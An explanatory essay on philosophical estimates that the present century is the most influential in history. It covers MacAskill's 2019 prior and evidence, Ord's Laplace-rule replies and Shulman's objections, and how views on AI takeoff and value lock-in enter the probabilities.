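# Estimates that this century is the most influential in history, and how AI timelines changed them

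## What it means to call a century the most influential

The hinge of history hypothesis is the claim that we live at the most influential time there will ever be, meaning the time when someone who wants the distant future to go well can do the most about it. Since 2019, several philosophers and researchers have tried to estimate the probability that this is true of the present century. Their estimates range from one in a million, before considering any evidence, to well above 10%. They disagree about what probability to start from, how much the evidence should change it, and what artificial intelligence (AI) will do and how soon.

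The name "hinge of history" goes back to Derek Parfit, a British moral philosopher who did much to make future generations a subject for ethics. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he called the part of moral theory that deals with them the most important, because "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". In the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011), he wrote, "We live during the hinge of history." He argued that the world had never changed so fast and that people would soon have the power to transform their surroundings, themselves and their successors. He thought that if they acted wisely for the next few centuries, humanity would get through its most dangerous period and its descendants could spread through the galaxy.

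In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill (2020) remarks that Parfit's books assert these claims only in passing, without arguing for them. Parfit came closest to arguing for them in a 2015 talk, where he said that the danger will ease once people have settled other planets, because an asteroid that wipes out one planet would then leave survivors elsewhere.

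Parfit's remarks matter most to people who accept longtermism, the view that our actions are better or worse mainly because of their effects on the very long-run future. The usual argument for it is that civilisation might last for billions of years, in which case nearly everyone who will ever live is still to come. But longtermism and the hinge hypothesis are separate claims, and a longtermist can think that the hinge is a thousand years away. MacAskill wrote *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), a post on the effective altruism movement's discussion forum, to distinguish the two claims because he kept meeting people who held both. His own credence in the hinge hypothesis was between 0.1% and 1%.

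### Influence per unit of resources

MacAskill compares how influential two times are by asking where you would rather send an extra unit of resources. Suppose you can give it to one of two altruists, one living in 1650 and the other in 1950, who both care most about the long-run future. The recipient must spend it on direct work, meaning doing good there and then, and may not invest it. If you would rather give it to the altruist in 1650, then 1650 is the more influential time. This is narrower than the usual idea of an important century, which is that a lot happened in it. As the unit, MacAskill suggests one megajoule of stored, usable energy, which might be grain in the past, oil today and antimatter some day.

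The measure is marginal. It concerns what one more unit adds to whatever people are spending already, and a century's total achievements don't enter into it. MacAskill's example is the 17th century against the 20th. The 20th may well have been the bigger deal, but only about a fifth as many people were alive in the 17th, so a single altruist could perhaps have done more in the earlier century. To put invented figures on it, suppose events in the 20th century settled three times as much about the long-run future. Divide that among five times as many people and each person's share is three-fifths of what it was in the 17th. The eventful century comes out as the less influential one. (Real influence doesn't divide equally, of course.)

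MacAskill's chapter defines influence using a model of philanthropy by the economist Philip Trammell. In the model, the good that spending does at a given time depends on how much people spend, how quickly returns fall as spending grows, and a scale factor for how good that time's opportunities are. MacAskill identifies influence with the scale factor. This differs slightly from the 2019 definition, because in a century that already had plenty of money for the long-run future, the scale factor could be high while an extra unit of spending did very little good. The 2019 definition is more useful for a donor deciding where the next pound should go.

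How influential a time is also depends on what people know. If a hunter-gatherer could have shaped the whole human future by some act but had no way of finding this out, MacAskill would call that moment pivotal but not influential, because nobody living then could have turned resources into expected good. People can be influential without using their opportunity, however. Someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would do and could have talked him out of politics would have been highly influential even if they never tried.

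Counting knowledge as part of influence makes sense if the aim is to decide who should have the money. Suppose the right project is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth nothing, and you have a 60% chance of choosing the right one while a later altruist has an 80% chance. The money then has an expected value of 0.6 if you spend it and 0.8 if they do, so passing it on is better as long as the transfer loses less than 0.2. A century with many turning points can therefore still rank below one with fewer turning points whose people better understand what they are doing.

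The philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, found this definition less clear than it looks. Expected good depends on whose probabilities are used, and MacAskill says to use ours. But by our probabilities, an ignorant person in 1600 could have done a great deal of good, even though their ignorance made them unlikely to pick the right act. Mogensen describes a fix, which is to ask what that person would have chosen, given their own beliefs, if they had been trying to do the most good, and then to judge that choice by our beliefs.

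Mogensen is more worried about the line between direct work and investment, a problem with no easy fix. MacAskill counts recruiting more altruists as investment, yet he seems to count spreading lasting values through a religious institution as direct work. Defining investment as whatever pays off in the distant future would make everything a longtermist does investment, which would eliminate the question of when to spend. Mogensen's complaint seems fair, because two people could agree about every fact of history and still rank the centuries differently if they drew this line in different places.

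The ranking matters because an altruist can invest money and give it later instead of giving now. MacAskill calculates that a fund earning a real return of 5% a year would be about 17,000 times as large after 200 years. Its trustees would also probably know more than we do. But if this century is far more influential than any the fund could reach, that growth may not make up for the opportunities missed by waiting, and the altruist should give now.

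### Credences and how evidence moves them

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. Their prior is their credence before considering some evidence, and their posterior is their credence afterwards. How much the evidence should change their credence depends on its Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

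Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test for it is positive for everyone who has the disease and for 1% of people who don't. A positive result is 100 times more likely if you have the disease than if you don't, so its Bayes factor is 100. Multiplying your odds before the test, 1 to 999, by 100 gives odds of 100 to 999, or a probability of about 9%.

If one person in ten has the disease, the same positive result raises the probability that you have it from 10% to about 92%. If one in a million has it, the probability rises only to about one in 10,000. A Bayes factor of 100 is strong by scientific standards. Riley Harris's *Summary* of MacAskill's chapter gives a figure of about 3, under plausible assumptions, for a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of significance (a p-value of 0.05). People who agree about the evidence for the hinge hypothesis can therefore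 reach probabilities that differ by a factor of thousands if their priors were far apart.

### Perils, lock-in and the vocabulary of AI forecasts

MacAskill knows of two broad pictures of the future that would make something like the hinge hypothesis true. One is the time of perils, the astronomer Carl Sagan's phrase for a period of unusually high extinction risk that is followed, if humanity survives it, by lasting safety. The later safety is necessary because if the risk stayed high, the future would have little expected value. David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* shows this with a simple model in which every century is equally valuable and equally risky. If the risk of ruin is 20% per century, the expected future is worth only four centuries like ours, compared with nearly a thousand if the risk is 0.1%.

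The other picture is value lock-in, an event after which the values that govern civilisation stay fixed for a very long time. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), also by MacAskill, uses a more careful definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which powerful actors might end up with many different values before the event, but afterwards all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to leave it. Writers on lock-in mostly focus on AI, because an AI system that keeps its goals and can copy itself might enforce a constitution indefinitely.

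Three terms from AI forecasting come up often in this debate. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Luke Muehlhauser, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, complained that readers kept underestimating how large a change that is. He charted six measures of human power and well-being, and the first industrial revolution changed them far more than the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars did.

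An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date when a given level of AI will arrive. For example, Open Philanthropy said in 2016 that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, which gives one point on such a distribution.

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. It is fast if it takes months or a few years, but usage varies. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom reserves "fast" for minutes, hours or days and calls a transition of months or years "moderate", while the AI researcher Paul Christiano judges speed by how abruptly world economic growth accelerates.

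### Five claims that people run together

Discussions of the hinge slide easily between the following claims.

- This century is the most influential per unit of resources. This is the hinge hypothesis as MacAskill put it in 2019.
- We are among the most influential people ever. MacAskill's chapter moves to this version because opportunities belong to people as well as to periods: a farmer in the Central African Republic may live at the most influential time and have no access to any of them. He also builds in that an astronomical number of people will live after us. Mogensen objects that this changes the subject, because for Parfit the hinge was a time when humanity's survival was in doubt.
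- This century is the most important in total effect, whatever one extra unit can do. Parfit's remarks are probably closer to this, although he spoke of "the next few centuries" and, as Peter Singer notes in *The Hinge of History*, not of this one alone. So is the "most important century" of the writer Holden Karnofsky, who explains in *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"* that he chose the phrase largely as a wake-up call about the stakes.
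- Transformative AI arrives this century. This is a forecast about technology, and it leaves open whether anyone can steer the result.
- An existential catastrophe happens this century. Bostrom's term covers the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, and also the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. A century can be very dangerous without being influential, if nobody can do anything about the danger.

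A hypothetical forecaster, Ines, can hold five different credences about this century without contradicting herself. She puts 80% on transformative AI by 2100. If it arrives, she thinks there is a 50% chance that it will settle who or what runs the world from then on, which makes 40% overall. She adds 2 percentage points for a war or pandemic that permanently ruins civilisation without AI being involved, so she puts 42% on this century being the most important in total effect. She thinks the outcome would be disastrous in a quarter of the cases where AI settles who or what runs the world, which makes 10% overall. Adding the 2 points for war or pandemic brings her credence in an existential catastrophe to 12%.

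She is far more doubtful about influence per unit of resources. If AI is about to determine how everything goes, governments and companies may be spending so much on it that one more donor makes little difference, or nobody may know which projects help. She assigns only a sixth of her 42% to cases where an extra unit of resources would do more in this century than in any other. That gives 7%, and she adds one percentage point for an uneventful century in which good opportunities happen to be cheap, for a total of 8%.

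For Ines and her contemporaries to be among the most influential people ever, the decisive decades also have to come while they are alive (she gives that a 50% chance) and an enormous population has to follow (75%). This brings her estimate to 3%, ignoring the small chance that they are among the most influential people even though some other century is the most influential. Her answer to how likely it is that this is the most important century could therefore be 42%, 8% or 3%, depending on what the question means.

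## 2019: MacAskill's estimate of 0.1% to 1%

MacAskill published *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* on 3 September 2019. He did not claim the ideas were original, and effective altruists had been discussing them for some time, but his was the first estimate to get wide attention. The forum's entry on the *hinge of history* lists an article by the journalist Kelsey Piper, which Vox ran three weeks later, about whether this is the most important century in human history.

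MacAskill began with what other people believed. Effective altruists who accepted longtermism seemed to him generally to give the hinge hypothesis more than 10%, and he thought many of the longtermists he knew would say more than 30%. These were impressions, and he had no survey behind them. He put his own 0.1% to 1% in a footnote, where he said that the range felt "very made-up and very unstable". (He has since raised it.)

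He called his position outside-view longtermism. Taking the outside view means reasoning from base rates and long trends instead of from a model of the particular case, so he expected past trends to continue and doubted that the present is a great exception. He didn't think this made work on extinction risk pointless, because with so much at stake, even a 0.1% chance that the hypothesis is true might justify spending heavily on whatever would be best if it were. A low credence matters more for how much longtermists should save, or spend on building a movement.

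### From a trillion years to one in 1,000

To get a prior, MacAskill took a trillion years, roughly when the last stars will form naturally, as an early date for the end of time. That is ten billion centuries. He gave civilisation a 0.01% chance of lasting that long, and 0.01% of ten billion is a million, so the expected number of centuries to come is at least a million, even without counting futures that end sooner. If each of a million centuries is equally likely to be the most influential, the chance that it's ours is one in a million.

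He thought that was too low, because people late in history have fewer people after them to influence. He therefore spread the chance evenly over only the first tenth of civilisation's history, which gives one in 100,000, and used this figure in the rest of the calculation.

A commenter, William Kiely, pointed out that it is wrong to infer a chance of one in a million from an expected million centuries. Suppose civilisation has a 0.01% chance of lasting ten billion centuries and otherwise ends after 100. Its expected length is still about a million centuries. But it has a 99.99% chance of lasting only 100, so the chance that any given one of those 100 is the most influential is about 1%. MacAskill agreed that he had "messed up this bit".

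MacAskill responded to the problem by narrowing the claim. Being the most influential of only 100 centuries would matter little to a longtermist, since hardly anyone would live afterwards. So in a March 2020 edit he set the prior at 1/n for a civilisation that lasts n centuries, and said the claim to estimate is that this century is the most influential and that an enormous future lies ahead. (His later chapter makes the claim about people instead of centuries.) If the future lasts ten billion centuries, the revised prior is one in ten billion, far below either figure in the original post. MacAskill's change therefore lowers the prior for the version longtermists care about, even though Kiely's correction raises it for the plain hinge hypothesis.

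The 2019 calculation starts from a prior of one in 100,000. Raising that to 10%, the least that MacAskill thought longtermists typically believed, requires a Bayes factor of about 10,000 (more exactly, 11,111). Statisticians call a factor of 100 decisive, and a randomised trial that just reaches significance has a factor of about 3. The case for a time of perils or for value lock-in consisted of informal arguments about events that hadn't happened, mostly without data, trends to extrapolate or a well-understood mechanism, and few outside critics had examined it closely. MacAskill couldn't see why such arguments should count for some 3,000 times as much as a good trial.

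He then estimated how strong this evidence might be by asking how often people who don't live at the hinge would have evidence that they do. If people in only one of the past 100 centuries had seemingly strong evidence of this kind, the rate is 1%. He thought this was a low estimate, and so favoured the hypothesis, since candidates include the lifetimes of Moses, the Buddha, Jesus and Muhammad, the Reformation, the start of the industrial revolution and the two world wars. If people at the real hinge would certainly have such evidence, the Bayes factor is 1 divided by 0.01, or 100, which raises a prior of one in 100,000 to about one in 1,000. With five such centuries instead of one, the factor would be 20 and the result one in 5,000.

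A weakness of this estimate is that it groups together all the reasons people have had for thinking their time was special, though a follower of the Buddha and a physicist in 1950 had very different reasons. How much we update should depend on how often people outside the most influential century would see the particular evidence we have, such as nuclear weapons and fast progress in computing. That might be much less than 1% of the time, because no century before the 20th had anything similar. It might also be much more if most future centuries have dangerous technology and rapid change of their own, and we can't tell which from past centuries.

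One commenter observed that people have also made the opposite mistake of failing to notice a turning point. Lucretius and Isaac Newton both noticed that many of the arts and inventions around them were recent, but they attributed this to the youth of the world or of humanity and didn't conclude that progress was speeding up. MacAskill correctly replied that this was no reason for a high credence. If people at real turning points often fail to notice, then people at a hinge are not certain to see evidence of it, which makes the Bayes factor smaller.

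### What lifts the figure

MacAskill listed several general facts that make the present century more likely than a randomly chosen one to be the most influential. We live early, and earlier generations can shape the values of later ones but not the reverse. Economic and technological growth is unusually fast, and the long-run trend suggests that the fastest growth ever may come fairly soon. Everyone also still lives on one planet, which makes cooperation easier and extinction more likely.

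On the first of these, he quoted a passage from C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man* that the researcher Carl Shulman had shown him. Lewis argued that if people in some age learned to make their descendants whatever they pleased, through eugenics and scientific education, everyone who came later would be subject to them and have less power than they did. Theirs would be the one dominant age in history. People in an early age couldn't do this without the technology, and Lewis chose the hundredth century AD as his example.

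MacAskill thought that these facts together should raise a person's credence substantially, though not to 10%, and he gave his range in a footnote to that claim. He didn't say how much each fact counted. Raising a prior of one in 100,000 to 0.1% takes a total Bayes factor of about 100, and raising it to 1% takes about 1,000. The bottom of his range therefore matches the calculation from past centuries.

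With a prior of one in a million instead, the same two factors would give 0.01% to 0.1%. MacAskill said he really didn't know what prior to use and that the choice could change the answer "by an awful lot", but a range of 0.1% to 1% is much too narrow to reflect that doubt. The philosopher Toby Ord, who favoured a prior thousands of times higher, told him that his conclusion depended mostly on the prior.

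The weaker claim that this is one of the ten most influential centuries is still unlikely. Its prior is ten times higher, at one in 10,000, but a Bayes factor of 100 raises that only to about 1%. MacAskill added that if a more influential time is still to come, the obvious plan is to invest for it, even if the present is also very influential.

### The deck in perfect order

A low prior is not enough to make a claim suspicious, because very improbable things happen all the time. If you shuffle a deck of 52 cards and deal it out, the order you get had a chance of about 1 in 10^68, but you believe it anyway. If the clubs come out in order from two to ace, however, followed by each of the other suits in the same order, you will suspect that nobody shuffled the deck.

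If a deck was shuffled at random, perfect order is exactly as improbable as any other order. But perfect order is likely if the deck is new and was never shuffled. Even if you were 99.99% sure that you had shuffled it, finding it in perfect order should make you almost certain that you hadn't, because a shuffled deck is almost never in order. MacAskill calls this kind of result "fishy".

For the hinge hypothesis, the second explanation is bad reasoning. If there are 100,000 centuries, one of which is the hinge, and people in 1% of the others wrongly conclude that theirs is, then people reach that conclusion by mistake in about 1,000 centuries and correctly in one. If you had concluded that you lived in the 1,047th most influential century, you'd have no such reason to doubt yourself, because no common error leads people to that answer.

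These numbers are the same as before, but the 1% false-positive rate is now attributed to faulty reasoning, so the fishiness argument shouldn't lower the estimate a second time. The argument does suggest where the false positives come from, and MacAskill named three biases that could cause them.

- Salience. We can see what is happening around us, but we can't picture the technologies and institutions of the future, and we take past events for granted.
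- Confirmation. People who want the world to do more about extinction risk, himself included, would be glad if others thought the risk was high, so they may overstate it without meaning to.
- Track record. People have often thought new technologies more dangerous than they were. His examples include the train, the bicycle, nuclear power and genetically modified crops.

MacAskill was wary of using bias to dismiss an argument outright. He said that his examples of technological scares were only anecdotes, and he wanted someone to do a fair count. His examples are all cases where people overestimated the danger, so the count would also have to include cases like asbestos and leaded petrol, which were more dangerous than most people realised.

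### Has influence been rising?

MacAskill's next argument doesn't depend on a prior. He would rather an altruist in 1600 had passed their money on to us than tried to improve the distant future directly, and he thought most longtermists would agree. Someone in 1600 knew nothing of AI, expected utility theory or how long humanity might last, and could easily have done harm. MacAskill thought much the same of someone in 1900, and even of someone in 1990, "before people became aware of risks around AI". He concluded that influence has grown because knowledge has grown. Knowledge will presumably keep growing, so some later time is likely to be more influential than ours.

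Science and social science are improving, including the ability to forecast. It is harder to say whether values are improving. A Victorian who just wanted Victorian values to prevail would have done better to act at once than to leave money to descendants with other aims. MacAskill is sympathetic to moral realism, the view that there are moral truths to discover, so he expects later people to understand better what is worth doing. The relevant fields are young. Population ethics, which asks how to value lives that may never exist, dates from the 1980s, and by his account modern work on how to act under moral uncertainty began only in 2000.

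Shulman disputed the history, pointing out that Alan Turing, John von Neumann, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky had discussed human-level AI and global disaster since the field began. Forward-looking people were gravely worried about engineered plagues in the early 20th century, when governments were developing germ weapons. Both dangers also appeared in well-known fiction. Shulman thought that a movement looking for ways humanity might die out would have found both, and could have made progress on arms control and AI safety theory.

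The record supports him. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on existential risk from AI, quotes Good's remark that an ultraintelligent machine would "transform society in an unimaginable way". Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline includes Jack Williamson's 1947 story *With Folded Hands*, in which machines ordered to guard people from harm take over every aspect of human life and lobotomise anyone who resists.

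MacAskill conceded that his claim was "at least too strong, and probably just wrong", but he kept a weaker version. He didn't know how likely an altruist in the 1950s would have been to choose to work on AI when other dangers were competing for attention. In the late 1980s the Foresight Institute, a group of idealistic futurists, concentrated on nanotechnology, which turned out to matter less. Hindsight aside, the weaker version seems reasonable to me, because an altruist could have listed AI among the dangers without knowing that it belonged at the top.

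Shulman's other objection is stronger. Influence is measured by what one more unit of resources achieves, and the first people to work on a problem usually achieve the most with each unit. Founding a field like AI safety does far more per person than making it 1% bigger later on. Eradicating smallpox achieved much more for the resources spent than today's global health projects, which have more people working on them. Shulman found it quite plausible that 1960 was a much better time for one more altruist to work directly on reducing existential risk.

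If so, influence may already have started to fall even though knowledge has kept growing, and the inductive argument loses its premise. This wouldn't make the present century the most influential, because 1960 was in the previous century. But donors can't spend money in the past, so those deciding whether to save need only compare this century with later ones, and a falling trend is a reason to spend now.

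MacAskill accepted that people have less influence when populations are larger, when more money is being spent, and when there is a greater chance that an earlier event has already determined the future. But he thought that living in a small population doesn't give people influence if there are no pivotal events to affect or they don't know how to affect them. If nobody can do better than chance until there are computers the size of solar systems, the most influential time will come when the population is enormous.

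MacAskill suggested several future candidates for the most influential time, among them a last world war that leaves a single global culture, the founding of a world government, and the settlement of other solar systems. Nations might auction off those systems, much as Russia once sold Alaska to the United States, and patient altruists could buy them cheaply if the other bidders cared little about the distant future. He also mentioned the settlement of other galaxies, which Shulman ruled out because the population by then would be billions of times larger. MacAskill thought Shulman was overstating the point.

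### Simulated hinges

In his last argument, MacAskill supposes that our descendants will run detailed simulations of their past, with people like us inside. Historians study the industrial revolution far more than fourth-century Indonesia, and simulators would probably prefer turning points too. So if you seem to live at the most influential time, you should think it more likely that you are in a simulation. If you are, there is less reason to work on preventing extinction, because your world probably has a short future and the simulators can always run another. Evidence that this is the most influential time should therefore raise your credence less in the claim that matters for action, which is that this is the most influential time and you are not in a simulation.

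MacAskill was reluctant to put much weight on this. He thought it more likely that some of the arguments for the hinge hypothesis weren't very strong.

Shulman replied with made-up numbers. In his example, people at the hinge can influence 10^60 future people, and simulators replay their lives 10^50 times, with copies who can affect nothing beyond their own lives. People at a less important time can influence 10^55 future people and have 10^42 copies. Even at the hinge, there are only one ten-billionth as many simulated lives as lives that the real people can influence. Nearly all the value of acting well comes from what the real people do, so it makes sense to act as the real people should. Shulman allowed that this might not hold if there were so many simulations that they contained most of the value in history.

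His reply depends on how you think about your choice. Suppose you can't tell which of the two times you live in and consider them equally likely. If this is the hinge, your chance of being a real person is about 1 in 10^50, so your expected influence is 10^60 divided by 10^50, or 10^10 people. If this is the less important time, your expected influence is 10^55 divided by 10^42, or 10^13 people, 1,000 times more. If you consider only your own act, you should therefore do what would be best at the less important time. MacAskill made a similar point: the most momentous time might be 1,000 times more likely to be simulated than the 20th most momentous without being 1,000 times more influential.

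But your copies reason exactly as you do, so whatever you decide, they decide too. If you choose for all of them together, the real person is always included, the comparison is between 10^60 and 10^55, and Shulman's conclusion holds. Another commenter defended this way of choosing, arguing that it matches the policy you would have picked in advance for everyone in your position.

### From a low prior to doubt about fast takeoff

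MacAskill gave no AI timeline in 2019 and no probability that transformative AI would arrive this century. AI mattered to his argument mainly because of a story he associated with Bostrom and with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. In the story, people probably develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) this century. AGI has roughly the full range of human abilities, and it quickly becomes superintelligence, which far exceeds those abilities. Either the superintelligence's own goals or those of whoever controls it then govern the rest of history. If we can affect which of these happens, this century is the most influential ever.

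People who find the story plausible tend to infer the hinge hypothesis from it. MacAskill argued in the other direction, that anyone who finds the hypothesis hard to believe has to reject the story.

A claim can't be more likely than anything it entails. If your credence in the hinge hypothesis is 1%, you can give the AI story at most 1%, and if you give the story 30%, you must give the hypothesis at least 30%. You can make the two numbers consistent by changing either one. If you had put 50% on AGI this century, 40% on a fast takeoff if AGI comes, and 50% on such a takeoff settling the future in a way that we can affect, the whole story would get 10%. To lower that to 1%, you would have to give the number of future centuries more weight than most of what you thought you knew about AI. That is reasonable if your three figures were little better than guesses, but much less so if they rested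 on good evidence. MacAskill took roughly the first view of the informal arguments of the time.

A fast takeoff this century also doesn't strictly entail the hinge hypothesis. When MacAskill first described the story, he included the condition that we can influence the outcome, but he left it out when he reversed the argument. A fast takeoff could determine the whole future without giving one more altruist any way to change it. The best time to affect a takeoff might also come well before it. If Shulman is right about 1960, AI could determine the whole future in 2040 and the 20th century would still have been more influential per unit of resources. Someone can therefore assign a probability of 20% to a fast takeoff this century and only 1% to the hinge hypothesis.

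## 2019: other priors and the higher estimates they gave

Many of the replies to MacAskill disputed the number he started from more than his view of the evidence. In the comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, Toby Ord agreed that the available arguments probably couldn't overcome a prior of one in 100,000, but he objected to the prior itself. This surprised MacAskill, who had expected people to disagree mainly about how strong the arguments for a time of perils and for value lock-in were. (Some replies did bring in further evidence, such as the long-run acceleration of economic growth.)

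### An event that can happen only once

MacAskill had spread his prior evenly over a fixed number of centuries. Ord thought this was the wrong shape. He said that if a range has a start but no known end, the prior should generally fall with distance, because any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. The hinge of history gives a further reason to favour early centuries, because extinction and a permanent lock-in of values can each happen only once, and so can happen in a later century only if they haven't happened before.

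Suppose everyone knew that such an event had a 1% chance of happening in each century, as long as it hadn't happened already. The chance that it happens in the 1st century is 1%. For the 101st it is 0.37%, because there is only a 37% chance that it hasn't happened by then. For the 1,001st it is less than one in two million.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had a rule for estimating an unknown chance. It starts by treating every value of the chance per century, from 0 to 1, as equally likely, so the average before any century has passed is 1/2. One century without the event makes the high values less likely, and the average falls to 1/3. After two such centuries it is 1/4, and after n of them it is 1/(n + 2).

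Ord thought the true chance was more likely to be near 0 or 1 than in between, so he preferred the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to those extremes. It gives an estimate of 1/(2n + 2), about half of Laplace's when n is large, which made his own case slightly harder to argue.

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, and Ord assumed that no decisive event had happened in that time. Laplace's rule then gives a 1 in 2,002 chance of one in the next century, and the Jeffreys version gives 1 in 4,002. He rounded these to 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 4,000, since the extra 2 only reflects how finely you divide up time. The rounded figures are 50 and 25 times MacAskill's prior.

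Ord added that his prior gave an equal chance to centuries 1 to 10, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 and so on. But Laplace's rule gives a 91% chance that the event happens in the first 10 centuries, 8% for the next 90 and 0.9% for the 900 after that. The chances are roughly equal only if each is conditional on the event not having happened before that range begins. After n centuries without the event, for any large n, there is about a 90% chance that it happens before century 10n. In a later comment, Ord correctly said that the probability of the event first happening in period n falls roughly as 1/n².

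### Counting lives instead of centuries

Ord thought history should be measured by the number of lives lived rather than in centuries. Human populations were tiny for most of prehistory, so about one in twenty of all the people who have ever lived are alive now. By this measure, the next century is more like a twentieth of history than a two-thousandth.

Counting lives instead of centuries replaces the 2,000 uneventful centuries with 20 uneventful blocks of lives, each about as large as today's population. Laplace's rule then gives roughly 1 in 20, or 5%, and the Jeffreys version gives 1 in 40, or 2.5%. Another commenter counted the years people had lived instead of the number of lives, and got about 1 in 7 and 1 in 14 respectively.

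The new clock raises the estimate by a factor of 100, a larger increase than Ord got by abandoning the uniform prior. Using it means assuming that a decisive event is more likely when there are more people who could cause it. This is plausible for inventions, wars and political movements, but the chance of an asteroid impact doesn't depend on population.

Raising a prior of 5% to 10% takes a Bayes factor of 2.1, and raising a prior of 2.5% to 10% takes 4.3. MacAskill's prior required a factor of 11,111. A randomised trial that just reaches significance has a factor of about 3, which would raise 5% to nearly 14%. This is why Ord could say that the available evidence easily takes his figure above 10%, although he didn't say how far above.

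MacAskill had been willing to let the evidence multiply the odds by 100, which would raise Ord's 5% prior to 84%. But this would probably count some facts twice, because one reason the present looks special is that so much of human life is happening now, and Ord's prior already includes that. If you count centuries instead of lives, the same factor raises a prior of 1 in 2,000 only to 4.8%, so Ord's argument for more than 10% depends on counting lives.

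Ord doubted that he could convince MacAskill that his prior was the best one. He called choosing a prior "a bit of an art", like choosing axioms. His main point was that MacAskill's conclusion follows only if you are firmly committed to a prior like MacAskill's. Someone unsure which prior to use might take a weighted average of the two. Giving Ord's 5% a tenth of the weight yields 0.5%, about 500 times MacAskill's starting figure.

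### Firsts and superlatives

MacAskill accepted that the case for counting people was strong and that early people were more likely to be influential. But he found it extraordinary that one moment would settle almost everything about the fate of the universe, that this moment would be roughly now, and that almost nobody else would have noticed. He felt that "a rabbit is being pulled out of a hat" if a prior made all this unsurprising.

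MacAskill thought that he and Ord were assigning priors to different claims. Ord had presented his 5% as a prior for the hinge hypothesis, but Ord had calculated the chance that a lock-in or an extinction happens this century, while MacAskill was asking whether this is the most influential time. MacAskill preferred his own question partly because it has a known frequency, since every population has exactly one most influential member. It is also closer to what a donor needs to know, since we might be unable to affect a lock-in this century.

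MacAskill suggested that anyone who wants to count people should change the claim to being among, say, the 100,000 most influential people ever. A uniform prior over the first 100 billion people gives each person a one-in-a-million chance of being in that group. Counting people can therefore produce either Ord's 5% or MacAskill's one in a million. A century with more people is more likely to contain a decisive event, but each person has a smaller share in the outcome, and Ord's calculation includes only the first effect. MacAskill acknowledged that his own figure should then rise, because so few people are trying to influence the distant future.

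He also applied Laplace's rule to other superlatives. For the first person who ever lived, n is 0 because nobody came before her, so the rule gives her a 50% chance of being the strongest person there will ever be, even if she knows that billions of people will probably follow.

With only three people, the probabilities of being the most influential add up to 3/4, when they should add up to 1 because one of them must be. The first person's probability is 1/2, the second's is 1/2 × 1/3, or 1/6, and the third's is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/12.

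Ord replied that he wouldn't use the rule for arbitrary superlatives in a population of known size. He would use it if nobody knew how many people there would be, because the thousandth person may never exist, which makes the first more likely to be the strongest. He would also use it for an event that can happen only once.

This seems a good answer for lock-in. The missing quarter in MacAskill's example is the chance that the event still hasn't happened when the third person dies. A lock-in may never happen, so its probabilities shouldn't add up to 1 over any fixed number of people. But the example shows that a prior for lock-in can't simply serve as a prior for being the most influential.

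Another commenter illustrated the distinction with people called Steve. The first year in which anyone has that name is likely to come early in the name's history, but the year with the most Steves could come at any time. The commenter thought Laplace's rule would give strange answers about the hottest day on Earth or the year with the most supernovas, but suspected that periods with many firsts tend to be unusually influential, which would somewhat favour early times.

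Ord argued that a century in which humanity dies out or locks in its values has a decent chance of being the most influential one. If so, he said, MacAskill's argument proves too much, because a tiny probability that this century is the most influential implies a tiny probability of extinction or lock-in this century. If the "decent chance" is one half, for example, MacAskill's final estimate of 0.1% to 1% implies at most a 0.2% to 2% chance that either event happens this century.

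Ord compared this to Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher", who is confident about the size of the universe just from reasoning about how many observers it contains. He found it especially odd because MacAskill based his low prior on the assumption of a long expected future, and that assumption is compatible with a 50% chance of extinction in the next century. He didn't consider the objection decisive.

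### Where to start counting, and what to count

The estimate from Laplace's rule also depends on when you start counting centuries. If you start with the industrial revolution, about 250 years ago, the chance for the next century is 22%. If you start with civilisation, say 5,000 years ago, it is 2%. Starting with the genus *Homo*, perhaps 2.5 million years ago, gives about one in 25,000. Starting with the first mammals, some 200 million years ago, gives one in two million, which is half the lowest figure in MacAskill's original calculation.

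MacAskill thought a uniform prior handled this better. Before considering any evidence, he would give himself a one in 5 million chance of being the funniest person in Scotland, one in 65 million for Britain and one in 7.5 billion for the world. These probabilities are consistent because they are for different claims.

Ord conceded that an unclear starting point makes Laplace's rule less suitable unless it is modified. He added that the problem is smaller if you count lives, because few people lived in the distant past. Moving the start from 200,000 years ago to a million would change the total only a little, but moving it forward to the industrial revolution would still matter, because most people who have ever lived had died by then. Another reader noted that a uniform prior needs an arbitrary end as well as an arbitrary start.

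MacAskill's last objection, which he held less firmly, was that the rule treats too many hypotheses alike. No values have ever been locked in, so neither have fascist values, Kantian values, or those of either of two kinds of utilitarianism. If the rule gives each of these four lock-ins a 5% chance this century, their total is 20%, four times the 5% it gives a lock-in of any kind.

Ord agreed that this was a problem. He proposed starting from a separate judgement about each kind of event, such as how long it would take to have an even chance of happening. He would then use Laplace's rule only to lower the estimate as time passes without the event. This removes the inconsistency, but the 5% no longer follows from the rule alone, because someone must first judge how likely a lock-in is.

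### An event that should have happened already

When a commenter asked what Ord's prior implied about the past, Ord admitted that it made the decisive event very likely to have happened already. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of getting through n centuries without the event is 1/(n + 1), or 1 in 2,001 for 2,000 centuries. Ord said that this "reflects poorly on the prior" but didn't quite rule it out. He added that anyone unsure whether the event was still to come, perhaps because the founding of the major religions might count, should take more seriously the possibility that it had already happened. The Jeffreys version does better, since it gives 2,000 uneventful centuries a chance of about 1 in 80.

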